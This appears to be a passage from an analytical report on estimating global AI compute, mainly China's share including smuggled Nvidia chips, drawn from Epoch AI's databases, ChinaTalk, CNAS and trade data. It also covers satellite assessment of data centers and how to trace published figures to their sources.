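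Coverage is much better for the largest sites. In *Largest AI Data Center*, from June, Epoch AI believes it has most of the sites that hold or will hold the record for largest from 2024 through 2028. Sites under 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a lot of compute. Most entries are in the United States, including 14 in Texas, but the database also has a 473 MW site in Malaysia and a few sites in China, including Huawei's at Horinger. A database like this is much better for finding the largest site than for comparing countries or owners.

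### What an outsider can repeat

The Federation mainly criticized Epoch AI's published method for explaining how to calculate power from cooling equipment but not how to analyze the images. The critic had annotated images for the project during a research fellowship. To fill the gap, the Federation's report provided a guide to each feature and a list of construction stages, from clearing the site through foundations, steel and roofing to installing the cooling.

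In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, the lead researcher on the GPU Clusters paper, argued that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips at a site or the power it uses. The Federation agrees that images can't show what is inside a building, but defends them as a check on construction and a rough guide to capacity. It considers them poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI did find one in Mississippi, but this is only a partial counterexample because it already knew the county and the owner.

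Epoch AI's documentation now covers part of what the Federation found missing. It includes annotated pictures of the three identifying features, a description of how substations differ abroad, and guidance on which images suit which task. Epoch AI also links each site to a spreadsheet with its dates, cooling units and calculations. Many sites have labelled images in an online viewer, so readers can check the fan counts.

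Some steps still depend on an analyst's experience. The documentation warns against confusing types of cooling equipment but doesn't explain how to distinguish condensers from cooling towers, which were confused at Fairwater, in overhead images. It gives no standard value for cooling overhead and no fixed rule for deciding when a building is operational. A recent image sharp enough to count fans costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so most outsiders will recheck Epoch AI's images rather than buy their own.

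## Estimating China's share of AI compute

Epoch AI's data center database has only a few sites in China, and Chinese companies disclose little about the chips they own. Estimates of China's compute therefore start from the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold there legally, the chips that Chinese companies designed, and the chips smuggled in despite US export controls. The smuggled chips cause most of the uncertainty in China's share of the world total.

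### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which stayed within the limits. They were about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. After the US banned them in October 2023, Nvidia sold China the much slower H20 until April 2025. Since Nvidia made these models for China, Epoch AI can assign their revenue to Chinese buyers without estimating each customer's share.

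The H20 shows how the count works. Epoch AI takes China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 as about 13% and adds $4.6 billion of H20 sales in spring 2025. Dividing by its price estimates for each year gives:

13% × $102.3 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million chips

$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 0.40 million chips

1.49 million chips × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100e

The other chip models add less compute. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Chinese customers bought H800s totaling about 116,000 H100e and A800s totaling 38,000. The A100s they bought before the first controls are harder to count, because Nvidia sold the same chip all over the world. ChinaTalk estimates them at 62,000 H100e, which brings its Nvidia total to 441,000, compared with Epoch AI's total of about 400,000. The two counts use much the same data, so most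 of the difference probably comes from the A100s, which went on sale in 2020, two years before Epoch AI's sales records begin.

Orders are a poor substitute for sales when estimating China's compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned in *The H20 Problem* that Nvidia was about to export over 1.3 million H20 chips to Chinese technology companies. Nvidia later wrote off hundreds of thousands of H20s that it could no longer sell, so an estimate that added those orders to past sales would have included many chips that never arrived.

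Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips and doesn't publish its sales. Epoch AI combines the estimates of outside analysts, who disagree widely, to get about 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. ChinaTalk splits Epoch AI's data into 600,000 Ascend 910Bs (202,000 H100e) and 650,000 of the newer 910C (499,000 H100e), so its similar total doesn't independently support Epoch AI's estimate. IFP reports that Huawei stockpiled chip dies and high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect, which probably explains some of the disagreement among analysts. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the stockpile is left, and analysts can't work out Huawei's output from current production alone.

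Huawei's output is growing. The sales database listed 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. If Epoch AI hasn't revised the earlier count, about 257,000 of those were sold in one quarter. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

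Cambricon is much smaller. Its 2025 annual report gives total units produced and sold across all product lines. Epoch AI bases a revenue model on those totals and checks it against analysts' estimates. ChinaTalk's estimate for Cambricon is 170,000 chips, or about 44,000 H100e.

The sales database leaves out China's other chip designers. The largest is Alibaba's T-Head, with about 470,000 chips, which ChinaTalk counts as only 70,500 H100e. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon and five smaller companies bring the group's total to roughly 160,000 H100e.

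### Diverted chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100e of compute into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two models. One starts from chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains outside China ("diversion"), and the other from the gray market where dealers sell smuggled chips inside China ("resale").

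For the diversion model, Epoch AI listed 12 cases from indictments, a plea deal and investigative journalism, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 27,000 | About 30,000 |
| Total | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

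Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the compute, and both are uncertain. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that arrived there, in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

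Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or may have an innocent explanation, so Epoch AI's model uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that went to China.

The model then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has detected:

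Smuggled compute = alleged compute that reached China × accuracy of the allegations ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI puts the accuracy at 80%, with a range of 61% to 94%. The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that journalists or investigators have discovered. This share can't be observed, so Epoch AI based its median estimate of about 25% on detection rates for other crimes, mainly tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It assumed a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching repeat offenders also exposes their earlier shipments.

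Midpoints give a rough version of the calculation. Three-quarters of the Supermicro compute, half of Megaspeed's and all of the smaller cases total about 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80% gives 153,000, and dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Some difference is normal because the median of a simulation with skewed inputs needn't match a calculation from midpoints.

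The result depends heavily on the detection rate. The same 153,000 H100e would imply 1.5 million at a rate of 10% and only 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI gives the upper end of the detection rate as 80% in its main text but 60% in a footnote. At 60%, the low result would be 255,000.

### The gray market in China

Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers advertise them and journalists can find the dealers. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

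Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year, a method it took from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

Some buyers import chips without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle 82% of smuggled chips, which raises the figure to about 143,000.

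A few very large dealers can sell more than all the others combined, so the average dealer sells more than the typical one. Treating each dealer's sales as an independent draw would average out these differences and make the total look too certain. Giving every dealer the same sales would make it look too uncertain. Epoch AI took a middle approach, varying each dealer's sales separately while also moving the whole market up or down.

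Epoch AI had fewer reports for 2025, so it widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger dealers from April to July, when the US had blocked the H20. The Financial Times reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period, and one company, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million. The resale model's estimate for the two years is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

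Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to diversion because its cases include specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, whereas averaging the two medians with more weight on diversion would give less than 615,000. The difference arises because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging the draws pulls the median towards the tail.

Averaging also narrows the interval. The top of the combined range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale. This narrowing is justified to the extent that the two models' errors are independent. But five of the 12 diversion cases are also evidence for resale, and some of the Supermicro servers may be the same ones that the Financial Times saw on sale, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range. Epoch AI calls it almost certain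 that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, although its own interval implies a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

The quarterly figures in this series deserve little weight. Epoch AI spread its 2024 total across the year in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier, so the rise during that year is an assumption.

### Rival estimates of smuggling

CNAS estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 chips had reached China illegally in 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling on this scale significantly undermined US export controls. ChinaTalk took this figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The following comparison comes from Epoch AI, with 90% intervals in brackets:

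| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

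The totals differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI believes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count as roughly 2.5 H100e each, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch AI also assumed fewer old A100s for 2024 than CNAS did. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips for 2024 as a full H100 and added 312,000 to get its total of 452,000. With CNAS's mix of chips, the total would be about 415,000.

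These estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. They are also sensitive to single news stories. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public. ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is only about 60% as wide as Epoch AI's on a logarithmic scale, which seems too narrow for an estimate that one indictment could move by 30%.

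*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. This is the newest rival to Epoch AI's figure, and it is higher. If the 1.5 GW is IT power, it would run Hoppers totaling about 1.0 million H100e or Blackwells totaling about 1.8 million H100e, at the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave. Epoch AI's figure stops at the end of 2025, so chips smuggled during 2026 may account for some of the difference.

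### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on court cases or dealers. The exporting and importing countries both record a shipment, so their figures should roughly match. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

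Smugglers have to deceive officials in Malaysia, which has required permits for shipping US AI chips since 2025, but they have much less reason to deceive Chinese officials. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian officials seized servers, falsely declared as electric components, that had arrived from one Asian country for re-export to another. Such false declarations would lower Malaysia's recorded server exports without changing China's recorded imports.

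Gaps in trade data also have ordinary causes, such as goods passing through a third country. If the whole $3.2 billion were smuggled AI servers, it would come to about 180,000 H100e at the Supermicro case's ratio of $2.5 billion to 141,000 H100e. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and at those prices the same money would have bought only 90,000 to 120,000 H100e. Either way, the gap should not be added to the 660,000, because some of the diverted servers in Epoch AI's list may have taken this route.

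Restricted chips also reach China by routes other than Malaysia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the nonprofit research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. It also examined who owns a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny. That sum matches what Megaspeed imported.

### China's share with and without smuggled chips

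Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI compute sold worldwide through 2025 is about 20 million H100e. China's part of it adds up as follows:

| Source | H100e through 2025 | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, legal sales | 400,000 | 2.0% |
| Huawei | 710,000 | 3.6% |
| Cambricon | 44,000 | 0.2% |
| Total without smuggling | 1.15 million | 5.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 3.3% |
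| Total with smuggling | 1.81 million (1.44–2.75 million) | 9.1% (7.2–13.8%) |

The denominator stays at 20 million in every row because the world total already includes smuggled chips. Nvidia recorded the revenue from them when it sold them to server makers or cloud companies. Smuggling changes only which country a chip is counted in. The owners database now lists these chips in a separate row instead of under "Other", although Epoch AI still says in its methodology, written in April 2026, that it doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips.

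The range in the last row reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling. Accounting for possible errors in the Huawei estimate would widen it. The calculation also omits the smaller Chinese designers, and adding their 160,000 H100e to both the numerator and denominator would raise China's share from 9.1% to 9.8%.

Counting smuggled chips also changes which company supplies most of China's compute. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source, at least in rated speed. Huawei does lead in legal sales, with 710,000 H100e to Nvidia's 400,000. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises Nvidia's total to 1.06 million, well ahead of Huawei.

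Rated speed is an unreliable measure of both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at answering users' requests. China's 1.5 million H20s therefore provide more than 224,000 H100e for that purpose. Huawei's chips may perform worse than their ratings suggest, since outsiders have tested them and their software much less than Nvidia's.

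The share may have changed in 2026 as US and Chinese rules shifted. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Beijing had let some in, and several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the Hong Kong stock is nearly as large as the median estimate of all compute smuggled into China through 2025. Whether it belongs in China's total depends on whether that total covers Hong Kong and chips in storage.

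### Why three databases give different shares

Epoch AI's own databases put China's share of AI compute at roughly 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on which one a reader opens.

| Database | What counts as China's | Period | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chip Owners | Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made | Through 2025 | 5–6% |
| AI Chip Imports | Chips that ended up in China | Since 2022 | About 10% |
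| GPU Clusters | Known clusters in China | March 2025 | About 15% |

The newest tracker, AI Chip Imports, opened in October 2026. From its customs and production data, Epoch AI finds that 72% of the compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. In principle, a country's compute is what it makes plus what it imports, minus what it re-exports. The owners database instead starts from Nvidia's reported sales to China, which don't include chips sold to companies in Singapore or the United States.

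Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between 5% and 10%. Chinese customs officers can record a server as an import even if US law forbade its export, as seems to have happened with Malaysian servers. Adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to the legal total gives 9.1%, close to the imports database's 10%. However, the two figures cover different periods, and the result must depend on whose customs records Epoch AI trusts. For Malaysian servers in 2024 and 2025, using Malaysia's figures instead of China's would remove up to 180,000 H100e, almost one percentage point of the world total through 2025.

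The 15% from GPU Clusters is the least reliable estimate of China's share of world compute, because the database's coverage is low and uneven. The missing Google TPUs make the US total too small, the missing H20s make the Chinese total too small, and nobody knows which omission matters more. At the end of 2024, China had about 520,000 H100e without smuggled chips and 680,000 with them, out of a world total of nearly 7 million, or 7–10%. Its share has fallen slightly since then, but it was probably never as high as 15% during this period.

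The Chinese entries in GPU Clusters are also hard to check. The database withholds the clusters' names and rounds their figures, apparently to avoid publicity that could lead Chinese owners to take the original sources offline. Rounding has little effect on the national total because the errors mostly cancel, but it can badly distort the figure for a single cluster. Rounding to one significant figure, for example, would turn 14,000 chips into 10,000. Without names, an outsider can't look for a second source, spot a duplicate or match an entry to a satellite image. The data center database is better for looking up an individual Chinese site because it names the sites and shows the satellite images.

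### Chinese official figures and IDC's

Chinese officials publish totals in exaflops, or 10^18 operations per second. A speech on the website of the National Data Administration, which a reader quoted below ChinaTalk's article, put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. The quotation doesn't give the number format, but comparing it with the H100's ratings narrows the possibilities:

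| Assumed format | Speed of one H100 (operations per second) | H100s needed for 1,590 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 × 10^12 | 24 million |
| 16-bit | 990 × 10^12 | 1.6 million |
| 8-bit | 1,979 × 10^12 | 0.8 million |

The 32-bit reading is impossible, because it would give China more compute than all the AI chips ever sold. The 8-bit reading would give it less than its legal imports and Huawei's chips alone provide. That leaves the 16-bit reading of 1.6 million, which is between the totals of 1.15 million without smuggled chips and 1.81 million with them. The official figure is therefore consistent with some smuggling but doesn't prove it, because officials may count older chips and chips from smaller designers that Epoch AI leaves out.

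The research firm IDC also publishes a total for China. The Chinese clusters that Pilz and colleagues found had about 190 exaflops in 16-bit format, or 10–20% of IDC's total. IDC's total would therefore have been between 950 and 1,900 exaflops, a range that includes the official figure.

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that a Chinese government program aimed for 300 exaflops in 2025. The official total of 1,590 exaflops can't be compared directly with that target, because the target is measured at 32-bit precision and covers national computing capacity in general, not just AI chips.

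China's industry ministry now aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small news site. If the ministry uses the same format as the speech, the target is about 6 times the 2025 level, which implies growth of 44% a year. The world's stock has been growing 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, so China could meet the target and still lose much of its share.

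### Huawei's campus at Horinger

A single site can show how Chinese capacity compares with American capacity, though it can't confirm a national total. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They bought high-resolution satellite images and estimated the buildings' power from their cooling equipment. They excluded one of the three zones because it had so few cooling towers. In the other two, they found four complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

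Water vapor above the cooling towers is a sign that a building is running, as are colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear in an image when the blades are moving. Three buildings showed such signs by August 2026. The local government announced a completion filing for the remaining building in September, and Epoch AI expects it to start operating in December.

Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, lists only 216 MW for the four buildings. Epoch AI multiplies the cooling-based capacity of 286 MW by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger district, which gives about 217 MW. A reader who compares the article with the database but misses this step might think Epoch AI had cut its estimate by a quarter.

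The three working buildings have 170 MW and an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e (interval 36,000 to 141,000). Cottier and Bye worked out the chip types from Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened, so the result can't be used as an independent check on the sales database. Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites.

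SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger but less than 6 times the IT power. Colossus 2 has about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 at Horinger. Relative to Colossus 2, the Chinese site therefore looks more than twice as large by power as it does by compute.

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If that search was thorough, China's roughly 1.8 million H100e must be spread over many modest-sized sites.

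Horinger is projected to have only 141,000 H100e in 2028. The next building could hold 100,000 Ascend 950 chips, but Epoch AI lowers this to 76,000 to account for occupancy, which adds 37,000 H100e. That is about 0.5 H100e per chip, compared with 0.76 for the older 910C, so counting chips would again be misleading. Hart reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of the same chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. At 0.5 H100e each, they would provide about as much compute as Horinger has today.

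### Chinese use of chips abroad

The totals so far exclude chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. As of April 2026, US rules generally allowed such use as long as the customer wasn't on a sanctions list and the use wasn't prohibited. According to a Wall Street Journal report retold in Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

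ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). The largest item is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate also includes Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia, rentals elsewhere and a multiplier for unreported deals. ChinaTalk calls this part of its count "the mother of all uncertainties".

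ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world's compute, with an interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million (9–24%). It adds the foreign chips to 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 Chinese-made. Without the foreign chips, the total is 1.82 million, almost the same as the 1.81 million calculated above. The agreement is partly luck, because ChinaTalk's lower count of smuggled chips is offset by its higher count of Chinese-made ones.

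A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the overlap among the smuggling estimates, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

The 14% figure measures use, while the 5.8% and 9.1% figures measure chips located in China. A chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as Oracle's in a table of owners and as Malaysia's in a table of locations. Anyone who counts it as Chinese in a table of users has to subtract it from another country's share. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users database doesn't show how much compute Chinese companies use because it covers only American developers.

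ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could train large models abroad, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader commented below the article that the delay matters little for training, and that Chinese rules on exporting user data are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because training needs fast links between the chips inside a data center, not between the data center and the company's office. The engineers in Malaysia also got around the distance by using hard drives.

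The cloud companies know more about who rents their chips than any of these estimators do. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say.

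## Tracing a figure to its sources and finding an independent check

Most readers see estimates of AI compute secondhand, in news stories or charts. To judge an estimate, they have to find the original, check what evidence it uses, and look for a second estimate based on different evidence.

### From a published figure back to its evidence

For a figure from one of Epoch AI's databases, the route is:

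1. Find out which database the figure comes from, when the user downloaded it, and in what unit.
2. Find the row. In Epoch AI's chip sales data, each row covers one type of chip over one period.
3. Read the row's notes and the matching part of the methodology, and list the inputs, such as revenue, price and customer share.
4. Open the code notebook, change the most doubtful input, and see how far the result moves.
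5. Check the changelog for revisions made after the download.
6. Follow the link for each important input to the document or report it came from.

Epoch AI keeps its notebooks for Nvidia, AMD and Google's TPUs in a public repository called ai-chip-counts. Step 4 doesn't help much for Huawei, because the main inputs there are other people's chip counts.

A well-known figure shows why the download date matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the same date is about 20 million. Both figures come from AI Chip Sales, so they are not independent estimates.

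The chart's labels for the last quarter are 11.38 million for Nvidia, 3.10 million for Google and 1.88 million for Amazon. Adding Epoch AI's 0.71 million for Huawei gives exactly the published total of 17.07 million. That leaves nothing for AMD, which had 1.02 million a quarter earlier. Epoch AI had apparently not yet estimated AMD's fourth quarter, and AMD's older chips fell out of the running total. The Nvidia data also stopped in October, and the Amazon figure predates the March correction to Trainium2. With the later figures, the two totals nearly match:

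| Step | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| AI Index total for the end of 2025 | 17.07 |
| AMD's chips through September | +1.02 |
| Nvidia's sales in November and December | About +1.6 |
| Epoch AI's later figure for TPUs | +0.64 |
| Correction to Trainium2 | −0.74 |
| Adjusted total | About 19.6 |

AMD's fourth-quarter sales and rounding could account for the rest. Anyone calculating growth from the chart would find that the world added 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 and only 0.5 million in the fourth.

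Copying can also introduce errors into an estimate. Voronoi, a chart-sharing site, has a ranking of companies that credits Epoch AI and covers sales from 2022 to mid-2024. It lists Google with 1.24 million H100e, including 320,000 in TPUs. The other 920,000 would be Nvidia chips, about 35% of all the compute Nvidia had sold by mid-2024, but analysts put Google's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 8%. The chart's creator probably swapped the TPU and Nvidia figures, since 320,000 H100e of Nvidia chips would be a more plausible 12%.

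### How each kind of evidence misleads

The ranking below is a judgment about which evidence best shows how much compute exists now. For a building due in 2028, a permit would be better evidence than any company's accounts.

| Rank | Evidence | What it is good for | How it tends to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audited accounts | Money received or spent in a period | The categories and dates don't fit the question |
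| 2 | Executives' public statements | Totals that nobody outside knows | Loose units, round numbers, plans that sound like results |
| 3 | Permits | The size an owner has applied for | Plans change, and backup power may not match demand |
| 4 | Satellite images | Whether a building and its cooling exist | The chips inside are invisible |
| 5 | Analysts' estimates | Splits by customer, product and quarter | Outsiders can't inspect the models |
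| 6 | Press reports citing unnamed people | Early news of deals | Orders, options and total project costs run together |

A reliable document can still mislead readers who don't check what its figures count. Cambricon's annual report implies that the company sold about 38,900 chips in 2024 across all product lines. Epoch AI concludes that only about 25,000 of them were the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's AI chip for data centers. The rest were small embedded chips that brought in around 470 yuan (about $65) each. A reader who took the total as AI chip sales would have overstated them by more than half.

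Nvidia's filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers but not their names. Epoch AI finds these shares of little use for estimating ownership, because most of the customers are server makers and other intermediaries.

Executives' statements have to be read closely for unit and tense, as with Nvidia's Blackwell count and Amazon's "landed" chips. Tesla gave investors its training capacity in H100e without explaining how it had converted its chips. A statement about chips already shipped is much stronger evidence than a target. Cambricon, for example, aims to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Bloomberg, more than four times what it sold in 2025.

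Permits and images work best together. A permit can show how much backup power an owner plans, and a later image can show how much cooling the owner has installed. Epoch AI warns that permits go out of date and that estimates from images have wide error bars.

Press reports of orders are a weak guide to deliveries. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. The customers canceled or delayed some of these orders after the racks overheated. Epoch AI therefore reasonably uses the report only as a sign that all four were still buying a lot from Nvidia.

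### Forty billion dollars for 400,000 chips

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, or $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI puts the usual price below $50,000 per chip even with the rack's networking included, so 400,000 chips should cost about $20 billion. In 2024 Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200 chips for about $15 billion.

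The 400,000 GB200s are probably single chips. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two B200 chips, so 400,000 modules would contain 800,000 chips at $50,000 each. But the site's eight buildings have room for only about 403,000 chips. Epoch AI also finds that people in the industry who quote a number of GB200s usually mean single chips.

The chip count is therefore sound, but the dollar figure is doubtful. Oracle's total capital spending was only about $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025. Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion may include an expansion of the site or may cover more than computing equipment.

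Both explanations roughly fit the $40 billion figure. The expansion to 2.1 GW that OpenAI later dropped would have raised a $20 billion chip order to about $35 billion. At Epoch AI's rates for whole data centers, the present campus would cost $31 billion to $36 billion, including land and buildings. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case the figure shouldn't be used to estimate chip prices.

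### The same few firms

A few research firms supply much of the evidence behind Epoch AI's estimates of sales and ownership:

| Firm | Prices and costs | Numbers of chips | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | H100s, GB200 racks, Trainium2 | Huawei, Cambricon, Trainium by quarter | Size of the hyperscaler discount |
| Omdia | | Amazon's chips in 2024 | Nvidia's and AMD's largest buyers |
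| Bloomberg | | Huawei's 910C | Nvidia's four largest buyers |
| HSBC | GB200 and GB300 racks | | Google's share of Broadcom's custom chips |

Epoch AI's price for an H100 is based partly on SemiAnalysis's work, so a close match between their prices is not a fully independent check. Epoch AI says that it relies heavily on analysts' public research and that its ownership data is no substitute for their paid research.

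The estimate for Huawei shows how much can depend on choosing one firm. For 2025, Epoch AI had these counts to work from:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

The H100e figures for the two firms use Epoch AI's conversion rates. SemiAnalysis's estimate has 15% more chips than Bernstein's but about 40% more compute, because more of its chips are the newer model. Epoch AI sided with SemiAnalysis for its detail and semiconductor expertise. That choice is reasonable, but it left Bernstein's estimate outside Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The US Commerce Department gave a far lower figure of 200,000 chips, which may cover only those made entirely in China.

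Firms that do work separately can produce very different estimates. Omdia estimated that Amazon installed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is about 500,000, based on a SemiAnalysis chart and Amazon's disclosure. Most of the difference is in older chips with about a fifth of an H100's speed, so the extra 800,000 would add only about 160,000 H100 equivalents, under 1% of the world total. Even so, close agreement between several estimates for a secretive company is a reason to check whether they share a source.

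### Epoch AI's databases feed one another

Comparing one Epoch AI database with another is an even weaker check, because each borrows from the others:

| Estimate | What it borrows | From |
|---|---|---|
| Each hyperscaler's Nvidia chips | Nvidia's total sales | AI Chip Sales |
| xAI's chips | Capacity of the two Colossus sites | AI Data Centers |
| CoreWeave's chips | Mix of chips and power per chip | AI Chip Sales and the data center method |
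| Type of chip at a site | What the site's owner was buying | AI Chip Owners |
| Share of the world's compute at known sites | World total | AI Chip Sales |

For example, Epoch AI puts xAI's holdings at about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That figure comes from the compute listed for Colossus 1 and 2 in the data center database, so adding up those sites would give much the same answer and is not an independent check. The xAI figure also includes chips mainly from when they start running, while the figures for other owners include them from the time of sale, so comparing xAI with Meta in that table slightly understates xAI.

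Some errors don't show up in the coverage estimate. Suppose Epoch AI assumes that Google switched to a newer TPU earlier than it did, and so overstates Google's compute by 20% in both the sales and data center databases. If Google has a quarter of the compute in each, both totals are 5% too high and coverage stays at 46%.

Epoch AI has removed one of these loops by excluding its own data center estimates from the ownership data it uses to guess what chips a site has.

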